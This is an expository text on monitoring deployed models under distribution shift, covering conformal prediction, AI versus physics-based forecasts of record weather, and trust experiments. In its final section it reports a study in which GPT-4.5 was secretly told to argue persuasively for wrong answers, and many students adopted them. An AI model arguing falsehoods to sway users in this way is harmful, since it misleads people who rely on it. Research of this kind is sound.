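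A test of average performance can miss a decline in one group of patients if another group improves. Dolin and colleagues therefore also suggest a test that compares the combined distribution of patients' features and the system's hits and misses before and after deployment. It can detect a shift in errors from younger patients to older ones even when the total stays the same. This test requires more labels, especially if the hospital records many features for each patient.

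### Checking again and again

The 5% chance of a false alarm in the first calculation applies to a single check. If the hospital repeats the test on fresh cases every week, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% if nothing has changed. If it instead rechecks all the cases collected so far, the chance is lower because the results overlap, but still well above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard statistical limit that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The limit met that target when they checked each series once, but when they checked repeatedly as data arrived, the share of series with at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

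The hospital could divide the 5% among all the planned checks, but each check would then need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so real declines would take longer to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use limits that hold at all times simultaneously. They calculate an upper limit for the old error rate from the original test cases. As new labels arrive, they update a lower limit for the new error rate, and they raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, even if the monitor runs for years. The method allows labels to arrive late or in batches and the data to keep drifting.

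When the data drift, however, this guarantee applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose the error rate was 5% for the first 1,000 cases and then doubled to 10%, and the tolerated increase is 2.5 points. The average reaches 7.5% only after another 1,000 cases, or 50 days at 20 cases a day.

One remedy is to start a new test with every case, so that some test always covers only recent data, but the hospital then gives up the lifetime guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 cases apart on average, or one day in the example. To guarantee an average gap of at least a year, the hospital would have to reduce each test's false-alarm chance to one in 7,300, which would make every test slower to detect a real decline.

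### Stretching a small number of labels

A hospital with few true labels can add artificial ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining cases and correct for its mistakes. Suppose the system's error rate on 1,500 new cases is 12% according to the second model's labels. On another 100 cases with known outcomes, the error rate is 11% according to the second model's labels and 9% according to the true ones. The second model therefore overstates the error rate by two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

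The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. If the second model is good, the estimate varies less than an estimate based on the 100 true labels alone, so an alarm can come sooner.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by gradually adding noise to pictures, with one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. At 20 labels a day, the combined method would have detected the breach after eight days, and the method that used only true labels after ten.

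A gain of two days is small compared with a label lag of two weeks. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed both alarms. The method also does not shorten the lag. The correction assumes that the true labels come from the same period as the unlabelled cases, but the hospital in the example would have to correct today's artificial labels using mistakes from two weeks ago.

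### Conformal prediction

Instead of claiming that a single answer is probably right, a system can give a set of answers that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to turn the output of almost any model into such sets. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the common "split" version. For a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, it works like this:

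1. The developers hold back some labelled cases, say 99, that they did not use to train the model.
2. For each of these cases, they calculate how far the prediction was from the true length of stay.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is three days.
4. For a new patient, the system gives every answer within three days of its prediction. If it predicts six days, the set runs from three days to nine.

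If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This holds even for a bad model, although its sets will be wide. For a diagnosis, the developers can replace the error in days with a score for how poorly each possible diagnosis fits the model's output, and the set will list every diagnosis that scores below the threshold.

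The computer scientist Aaron Roth explained two weaknesses in the guarantee for prediction sets at a workshop for the US Army, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). The guarantee is an average over everyone, so if the sets are right for 95% of people, they could always be wrong for a group that makes up less than 5% of the population. It also depends on new data coming from the same distribution as the old.

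### What a shift does to the guarantee

The share of sets that contain the truth is called the coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a shift can lower it by at most the total variation distance between the old data and the new. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. When the mix of routine and unusual cases moves from 90/10 to 40/60, and nothing else changes, the distance is

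½ × (|0.90 − 0.40| + |0.10 − 0.60|) = 0.5.

A guarantee of 90% thus becomes a guarantee of only 40%, and coverage can actually fall that low. If the sets always contain the truth for routine cases and never for unusual ones, coverage is 90% under the old mix, as promised, and 40% under the new one.

The loss will usually be smaller. If coverage is 93% for routine cases and 63% for unusual ones, it is again 90% under the old mix but falls only to 75% under the new one. But the hospital could claim 75% in advance only if it had measured coverage separately for each kind of case. If the relation between features and outcomes has also changed, the distance is larger, and at a distance of 0.9 the guarantee disappears.

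Statisticians have found less pessimistic limits. The sets depend only on the model's errors, so a change in a feature that the model ignores need not affect the limits. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces the total variation distance with the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the errors, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the new limit still allows an interval with 90% coverage where the older one gives no guarantee. But a hospital can't calculate either distance for the errors without new labels, which it needs to measure the new errors.

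Barber and colleagues give recent cases more weight when they set the threshold. On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. If the data have not changed, the weighted version keeps the full guarantee. Choosing weights involves the same trade-off as choosing a window, because weighting recent cases heavily leaves few cases to set the threshold. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) chooses a window in much the same way as Han, Huang and Wang do, and sets the threshold from the cases in it.

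### Auditing with a few new labels

If a hospital can label a fair sample of its new cases, it can use them to set a new threshold and again promise 90% coverage on average. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, try to make that promise more useful for difficult cases. They leave the old model unchanged and divide the new labelled cases into two parts. They train a small "audit" model on one part to predict where the old model will be wrong, then use the other part to set the threshold so that the prediction sets are larger where the audit model predicts errors.

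The method was tested on recognising tumours in tissue slides, using between 200 and 2,000 new labels. Nine-tenths of the slides came from the hospital that had supplied the training data and one-tenth from another. Every method tested reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on the slides where the old model was unreliable. The audited version did better on those slides, and its prediction sets were about as small. Retraining the old model on the new labels produced sets that were too large and did not distinguish easy slides from hard ones.

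At 20 labels a day and a two-week lag, 200 labels would arrive in 24 days and 2,000 in almost four months. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to get a good audit model from very few labels, particularly since the method has to split them. A hospital could finish the smallest audits soonest after a change, but they are also the least reliable.

### How many labels useful sets require

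A stronger guarantee is that the sets will contain the truth 90% of the time for each possible answer, so that a system cannot make up for missing a rare disease by recognising a common one. A system can always meet this guarantee by listing every possible answer, but such sets are useless. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many new labels are needed to meet it with useful sets. The paper first proves that old labels and any number of new inputs are not enough in general, for the same reason that no formula can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift.

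To leave an answer out of any set, the system needs a threshold for that answer, and the audit must show that the threshold is high enough. Suppose the hospital has *m* new labelled cases of one disease. The chance that all of them score below the level that covers 90% of such cases is 0.9ᵐ. Until this chance is tiny, the right threshold might be higher than any score in the audit, so the only safe policy is to include the disease in every set.

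Han, Qu and colleagues want 95% confidence in all the thresholds together, so the chance of error allowed for each one shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. With 60 answers, their method needs 74 labelled cases of each, or 4,440 in total, before it can rule out any answer. Collecting those at 20 a day would take more than seven months, even if all 60 answers were equally common. With 79 labels for each answer, its sets of possible answers were still 4.4 times as large as those from a simpler method without the joint guarantee, and with 149 labels they were 2.25 times as large.

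A yes-or-no system needs far fewer labels, since the same formula gives 42 labels for each answer. But if only 7% of patients have sepsis, as in the Michigan validation, the hospital must label about 600 patients to find 42 with sepsis. Including the lag, this takes about six weeks.

Their experiments show why a guarantee for each answer can be worth having larger sets. When a model used a threshold calculated from clip art and was tested on photographs of everyday objects, its sets contained the correct answer 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst of the 65 kinds of object. Separate thresholds for each kind, also calculated from the clip art, raised the lowest figure to 86% and doubled the average size of the sets. But when the data changed from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds lowered the average coverage for the worst-covered tenth of the kinds from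 87% to 78%. A user could not have predicted from the old data whether separate thresholds would raise or lower coverage for the worst-covered kinds.

### Thresholds that adapt

Another approach is to adjust the sets after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a permitted miss rate of 10% and change it by a simple rule:

new setting = old setting + 0.005 × (0.10 − miss),

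where "miss" is 1 if the last set did not contain the truth and 0 if it did. After a miss, the setting falls by 0.0045 and the next set becomes wider. After a hit, it rises by 0.0005 and the next set becomes slightly narrower. The two movements cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss.

The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% however the data change. Gibbs and Candès prove that, with these values, the miss rate after *T* cases differs from 10% by at most 181/*T*. After 1,000 cases, the permitted difference is 18 percentage points, so the guarantee is of little use. After 10,000 cases it is 1.8 points, but collecting that many takes well over a year at 20 cases a day.

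These are worst cases, and the method did much better on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how sharply 12 share prices would move. For the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis when the sets used a fixed threshold, but stayed near 90% when the threshold adapted. However, they averaged coverage over about two years of trading at a time, which can hide several bad weeks.

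The guarantee covers the average over many cases, not the next case. At 20 cases a day, a 90% rate over 1,000 cases allows 100 misses, which could all fall within the same five days. A method that listed every possible answer for nine cases in every ten and gave an empty set for the tenth would also reach exactly 90%. Label lag makes bad periods more likely, because the rule can't adjust the next set until the last outcome is known. With a two-week lag, the hospital would issue 280 sets after a change before the first new miss could widen a later one.

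Strict control of the long-run rate can make individual sets worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares such rules with an ideal method whose every set has exactly a 90% chance of containing the truth. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal method would typically have 1,000 misses, give or take 30. A rule that had to keep the total within ten of 1,000 would, after a run of bad luck, have to widen later sets that were already the right size.

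Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this drawback if the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases, which is the rate at which chance variation grows. Their method follows ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the total is about to break the limit. With any tighter limit, the chance of a miss must fluctuate more from case to case, even on data that never change.

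Other researchers have tried to speed up the adjustment. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses new data to revise past errors, but its guarantee still covers only the long run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits for shorter periods, but they require the chance of a miss to change smoothly with the setting, and they weaken the more the ideal setting moves during the period. In the first weeks of an epidemic, a doctor therefore could not read the 90% as the chance that the current patient's set contains the right diagnosis.

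## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather services get far more outcome labels than hospitals do, and within days. Many now run AI models alongside physics-based ones, and the AI models often do better on ordinary weather. But the most important forecasts concern weather more extreme than any in the training data. In 2026, researchers using much of the same data reached opposite conclusions about how well AI models forecast such weather.

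### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step, starting from an estimate of the current weather. The usual benchmark is HRES, which has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and is the most detailed single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learn from ERA5 instead of using these equations. ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to cover the whole globe. During training, the developers give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjust it until its predictions of later states are as close as possible to what followed. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, with each step after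 the first using the previous output as input. Once trained, such models need thousands of times less computing than physics-based ones, although most still rely on a physics-based system to estimate the starting state of the atmosphere.

### Warmer weather than the training data

Many of these models were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and the climate has warmed since. Scripps News' *Earth logs hottest August ever as global heat blows past climate threshold* (2026) reports the most recent global record, and Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that western and central Europe had two record-breaking heatwaves within two months. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat records over land now occur several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

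A model trained on the whole globe may still forecast a local record accurately. London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but that temperature is common in Delhi. If air behaves the same way in both places, the shift is a covariate shift, and the model may have learned what it needs from other regions.

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested three AI models on a much larger change. The models made ten-day forecasts from every day of 2049 in a physics-based simulation of a world 2.9 degrees warmer than before industrialisation and about 1.5 degrees warmer than 2023. Their typical errors were about as large as for 2023, which suggests that weather systems move and develop in much the same way in a warmer climate.

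Two of the models nevertheless drifted back towards the cooler climate of their training data. ECMWF's own AI model cooled by 0.04 degrees a day, or 0.4 degrees over the forecast. Huawei's Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.07 degrees a day, but it also cools by 0.03 degrees a day in today's climate, so the warmer climate explains only part of its drift. GraphCast had almost no error in the global average because its cold errors over land cancelled its warm errors over the tropical oceans.

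One cause of the drift is that the models have no information about sea ice. Near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost ice, all three models' forecasts cooled strongly, as if the ice were still there. For a model without that input, the loss of ice is a concept shift, because the same state of the atmosphere now leads to different weather.

The test is limited because there are no observations from 2049. It measured how closely the AI models agreed with a physics-based simulation, and two of the AI models had received extra training on data from the same family of physics-based models.

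### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the models on real weather. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. Because each month has its own records, a mild January day can count as a heat record.

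In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time of day, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of them. Even so, fewer than one in 1,000 of the year's roughly 179 million cases (244,450 cells at two times a day) was a heat record. If a model's errors were four times as large on heat records as on other cases, its overall typical error would rise by less than 1%, so a good average score provides almost no evidence of how well a model forecasts records.

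Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between forecast and outcome), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was greatest in the first few days, when forecasts are most useful for warnings. The results for 2018 were similar.

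The AI models usually underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold. They also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. HRES's errors grew much less as that margin increased.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that AI models interpolate between past weather patterns and have no basis for forecasts beyond them, whereas the equations in HRES apply at any temperature. They conclude that warnings should not depend on AI models alone, and that weather services should keep running both kinds of model.

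### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme can make a perfect forecast look bad. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. The best single forecast is 38, because no other number has a smaller average squared error. On 16% of such days, the temperature will break the record. The average on those days is

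38 + 2 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 41,

where 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above the mean and 0.159 is the area beyond that point. Someone who checks only the record-breaking days will conclude that the forecasts are three degrees too cold. On the other 84% of days, the same forecast is about 0.6 degrees too warm, and the two errors cancel out.

A forecaster who said 41 degrees on all these days would do much better on record-breaking days, with a typical error of 0.9 degrees instead of 3.2, but worse over all days, with 3.6 instead of 2. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated this effect with simulated data in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Adding 2.5 to every perfect forecast raised the average squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all outcomes, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the highest 5%.

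The forecaster's dilemma is that if the public judges them only after disasters, forecasters have a reason to predict disaster every time. The dilemma also applies well outside weather forecasting. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast predicted the high demand.

The same arithmetic can produce errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken. The forecast of 38 looks 4.7 degrees too cold if we count only days above 42 degrees, and 6.6 degrees too cold if we count only days above 44. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens for any perfect forecast of the mean. We would therefore expect the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found whether or not AI models have a soft upper limit.

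Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem. They selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had predicted a record. This avoids the problem because an unbiased forecast of 41 degrees should be followed by 41 degrees on average. HRES again had the smaller errors. The check covers only one AI model and far fewer cases, and it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict. But it shows that selection by outcome cannot fully explain HRES's advantage.

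### Single forecasts that represent different things

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic models, which give one value for each place and time. Training that penalises squared error teaches a model to predict the average of all the ways the weather might develop. HRES also gives one value, but that value comes from a single run of the equations and represents one possible future. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the two kinds of forecast are not comparable.

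Suppose the temperature averages eight degrees above normal on days when a single run predicts ten degrees above normal. An AI model with the same information will learn to predict eight. Its errors over all such days will be smaller, but the single run's prediction will be closer on the hottest of them. A test on record-breaking days would therefore favour the single run, although both models have the same information.

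A probabilistic model avoids the problem by producing many possible futures, called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. In the example above, a perfect ensemble would give a 16% chance of breaking the record, and a warning service could act on that figure even though the average forecast was only 38 degrees. ECMWF has run a physics-based ensemble for years, and AI ensembles can now be compared with it.

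### AI ensembles against the physics-based ensemble

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of an earlier model, GenCast. They examined forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

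Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records in this way. In the example with a mean of 38 degrees, the real temperature exceeds all 50 members on one day in 51, or about 2% of days, and nearly all those days break the record. Since 16% of days break the record, the temperature exceeds every member on about 12% of record-breaking days. This share depends on how predictable the records are, but the AI ensembles' figures are close to 12%, and the physics-based ensemble's are much higher.

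For London on 19 July 2022, all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble predicted temperatures below the one that occurred, both 12 and 36 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave that temperature a substantial probability. However, their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecast probabilities on every day, including days without records, so false alarms counted too. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Heat records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right on average.

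This is strong evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, but part of their advantage over physics-based ensembles comes from a familiar, correctable fault in those ensembles. Their members are often too similar near the ground, so weather services adjust them using past errors. After a simple adjustment of this kind, only 9–16% of records exceeded every member's forecast, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The adjusted ensemble still scored worse than the AI ensembles, and it now predicted records too often.

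Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using a coarser grid and forecasts of two to ten days. Their main score includes every day but uses only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. It penalizes a forecast for giving too little probability to such extreme weather when a record falls, and for giving any probability to a record when none falls.

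Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. Two of the three better ensembles lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

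The advantage for heat mostly grew as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record, which does not fit a simple upper limit. But at the highest threshold they discuss in detail, which is two standard deviations of local variation above the record, only 28 heat cases remained, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

A better overall score also does not always mean better forecasts of the records themselves. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting record heat two days ahead came from days without a record, when it gave a record a lower probability. On days when records fell, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are valuable, because people stop listening to warnings that are repeatedly wrong. But the overall score is of little use to a city whose main concern is a heatwave that arrives without warning.

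### Which estimate of the weather to believe

This last result seems to conflict with the finding that WeatherNext 2 misses far fewer heat records than the physics-based ensemble. A likely reason is that the two studies used different estimates of past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. Both estimates fill the gaps between observations with a physics-based model, but the operational analysis uses a newer version and a finer grid.

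ERA5 and the operational analysis agree well enough on ordinary days but poorly on records. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

This can decide which model wins. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records that ERA5 showed for 2020 and calculated the errors of forecasts made two days earlier, first against ERA5 and then against the operational analysis. The forecasts and the selected cases were the same both times. The typical errors, in degrees, were:

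| Model | Against ERA5 | Against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Of the four models, HRES scored worst against ERA5 and best against the operational analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of measuring each model against its own reference, so that no model is penalized for differences between the two datasets. In this table, that means comparing 0.87 for HRES with about 1.4 for the AI models. HRES also did best when they used the operational analysis as the reference for every model, as expected from the right-hand column.

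Their check against selection by outcome has the same weakness. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated it with the standard version of GraphCast and found 1,716 cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a heat record. In these cases, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 degrees, compared with 1.31 for HRES), but HRES had the smaller error against the operational analysis (0.90 degrees, compared with 1.09 for GraphCast).

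Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analysis more reliable than ERA5 because it uses more observations and shows more detail in mountains. If they are right, the ERA5 results that favour GraphCast or some of the AI ensembles deserve less weight. Measured against the operational analysis, three of the four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the threshold for a heat record. The exception was WeatherNext 2, whose developers had given it extra training on that analysis. However, the analysis comes from the same system as HRES, so the two may share errors that comparing them cannot reveal.

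Wessel and colleagues also checked the ensembles against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles again did better. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours. However, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid cell averages over many kilometres, so no global ensemble captures local peaks well without further adjustment. The station test supports the AI ensembles on heat in 2022, but it does not cover cold, wind or the deterministic models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

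### Missed records and false alarms

The choice of score can change which model ranks best, even when the forecasts and the reference stay the same. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with HRES and three deterministic AI models for 2022, using the operational analysis as the reference throughout. Co-author Zhongwei Zhang was also the lead author of the earlier study that found physics-based models superior.

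When errors were measured only on days with records, HRES generally came first, as in the earlier study. Under a score that covers all days but concentrates on values beyond the record, HRES did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times, and Microsoft's Aurora was usually best. A third method, which recalibrated every model's forecasts before scoring them, produced no consistent winner.

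Their published rates explain why. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, with all lead times from one to ten days taken together, the rates imply:

| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES predicted about twice as many of the records as Aurora, but it also produced nearly nine times as many false alarms. A score calculated only on days with records leaves out those false alarms, whereas the score on which Aurora did better can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

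Neither score necessarily reflects what a weather service needs. If it switched from Aurora to HRES, it would catch 263 more records but would also raise 878 more false alarms, about 3.3 for each extra record. If failing to warn of a deadly heatwave is worse than 3.3 unnecessary warnings, HRES is the better choice of the two as they stand. A company that shuts down a factory after every warning might prefer Aurora.

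The service could also issue warnings when Aurora predicts a temperature slightly below the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather, which had the least. Most of the difference in the models' scores came from calibration. As with the drifting hospital systems, poor calibration is easier to fix than a lack of information, if someone notices it and has enough past cases to correct it.

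*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper, reported results more favourable to AI. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most of its tests for 2020, including at record thresholds. But the method recalibrates the forecasts on the same data used to score them. It therefore measures how good the forecasts could have been with the best possible correction, which a weather service could not have known in advance.

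### Wind and the remaining dispute

The case for physics-based models is strongest for wind. In the 2020 comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the physics-based model HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records, whichever dataset they used to select the records and whichever they used to measure the errors. Choosing cases because a record occurred may explain part of this result. When they included only cases in which both HRES and an AI model had predicted a wind record, the AI models did better against ERA5, and the results against the operational analysis were mixed.

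Extreme wind is also likely to be hard to forecast because a storm's strongest winds occupy a narrow band, whereas temperature varies smoothly over large areas. If a storm could take several paths, averaging the winds from each path gives a broad area of moderate wind that matches none of them.

Ensembles should avoid this averaging, but they have not solved the problem. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better forecasts of the storm's position for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models may have learned this error from their ERA5 training data, which also understates the peak winds of cyclones.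 Extra training on the operational analysis did not remove the error.

It is still unclear whether AI models have a general difficulty with conditions beyond their training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule this out, and show only that it does not currently make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI model forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones, which suggests that such examples matter. They also mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A local record is therefore an imperfect test of extrapolation. A more direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model, and Wessel and colleagues recommend more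 work of this kind.

### Why weather is a favourable case

Researchers could have this argument only because they had so much evidence. A three-day forecast can be checked against the actual weather after three days, whatever anyone decides in the meantime. A heat warning may save lives, but it does not lower the temperature, so weather services avoid a problem that hospitals face, where an alert can look false because doctors acted on it and prevented what it predicted.

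Labels for records are much scarcer than labels for ordinary weather. In a stable climate, the chance that a given month is hotter than the same month in all of the previous 39 years is one in 40, so a single city would set a monthly heat record about once every three years. Warming shortens the wait, but researchers who used only one city's data would still need decades to judge a model. By pooling data from the whole world, they get hundreds of thousands of cases in one year. Pooling makes sense because the same physics applies everywhere. Hospitals' results are harder to pool because their patients, equipment and routines differ.

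Physics also provides a reason to trust a forecast before the outcome is known, independent of the model's past score. The equations of motion do not change when the temperature passes the highest value on record, and scientists have tested them in many other settings. No comparable equations predict which patients will develop sepsis, so a hospital in a new epidemic has little evidence besides past cases.

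Theory provides only limited evidence, because a forecasting model also contains approximations for processes too small for its grid, and errors in its starting estimate grow with time. Despite using correct equations, HRES predicted heat records about 50% too often in 2022, and the physics-based ensemble missed many of the heat records that occurred. Theory gives a reason to expect that a model will not suddenly fail at a record, but the size of its errors has to be measured.

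Physics-based models can also supply test cases for conditions that have not yet occurred, as the simulated weather of 2049 did. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes the same approach for AI models that add local detail to coarse climate projections. Researchers treat a detailed simulation as the real world and test the AI model on future conditions excluded from its training. Such models can underestimate future climate change if they are trained only on the past, and they do better when their training includes warmer climates. The test results are only as reliable as the simulation, but researchers can get them before the conditions occur.

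Comparing AI forecasts with those of a physics-based model can also reveal errors before the outcome is known. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to make errors on the same records, perhaps because they learned from the same data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. A physics-based model is likely to fail for partly different reasons, although the two kinds of model are not fully independent, since ERA5 and the starting estimates come from physics-based systems. If one predicts 38 degrees for Thursday and the other 42, the forecaster knows on Monday that at least one of them is wrong and can prepare for the hotter forecast.

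## Experiments on how people judge an AI's accuracy

Weather forecasters soon learn whether a forecast was right, and can often compare two kinds of model in the meantime. Most people who take advice from an AI can do neither. To test whether people can still tell when the system has stopped being competent, researchers have set in advance how often an AI will be right, then recorded whether people follow its advice.

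### Assistants that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology undergraduates 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each student then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with a chatbot, GPT-4.5, and answered those questions again.

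The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which answers to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

In one experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In another, 128 students received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation:

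| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. With feedback, students relied less on the chatbot that had always been wrong, but most still adopted its answer. Few seem to have chosen the other answer, although on a question with two answers, doing so makes an adviser who is always wrong as useful as one who is always right.

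Each student felt unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easier. A third experiment, with 420 students, therefore used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 21% of students gave in to the chatbot that had always been wrong, compared with 48% without feedback.

For the students whose chatbot had always been right, its first wrong answer was something like a sudden distribution shift. Among those who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. This comparison was not one of the study's planned tests, but it suggests that confirming an adviser's good record can make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

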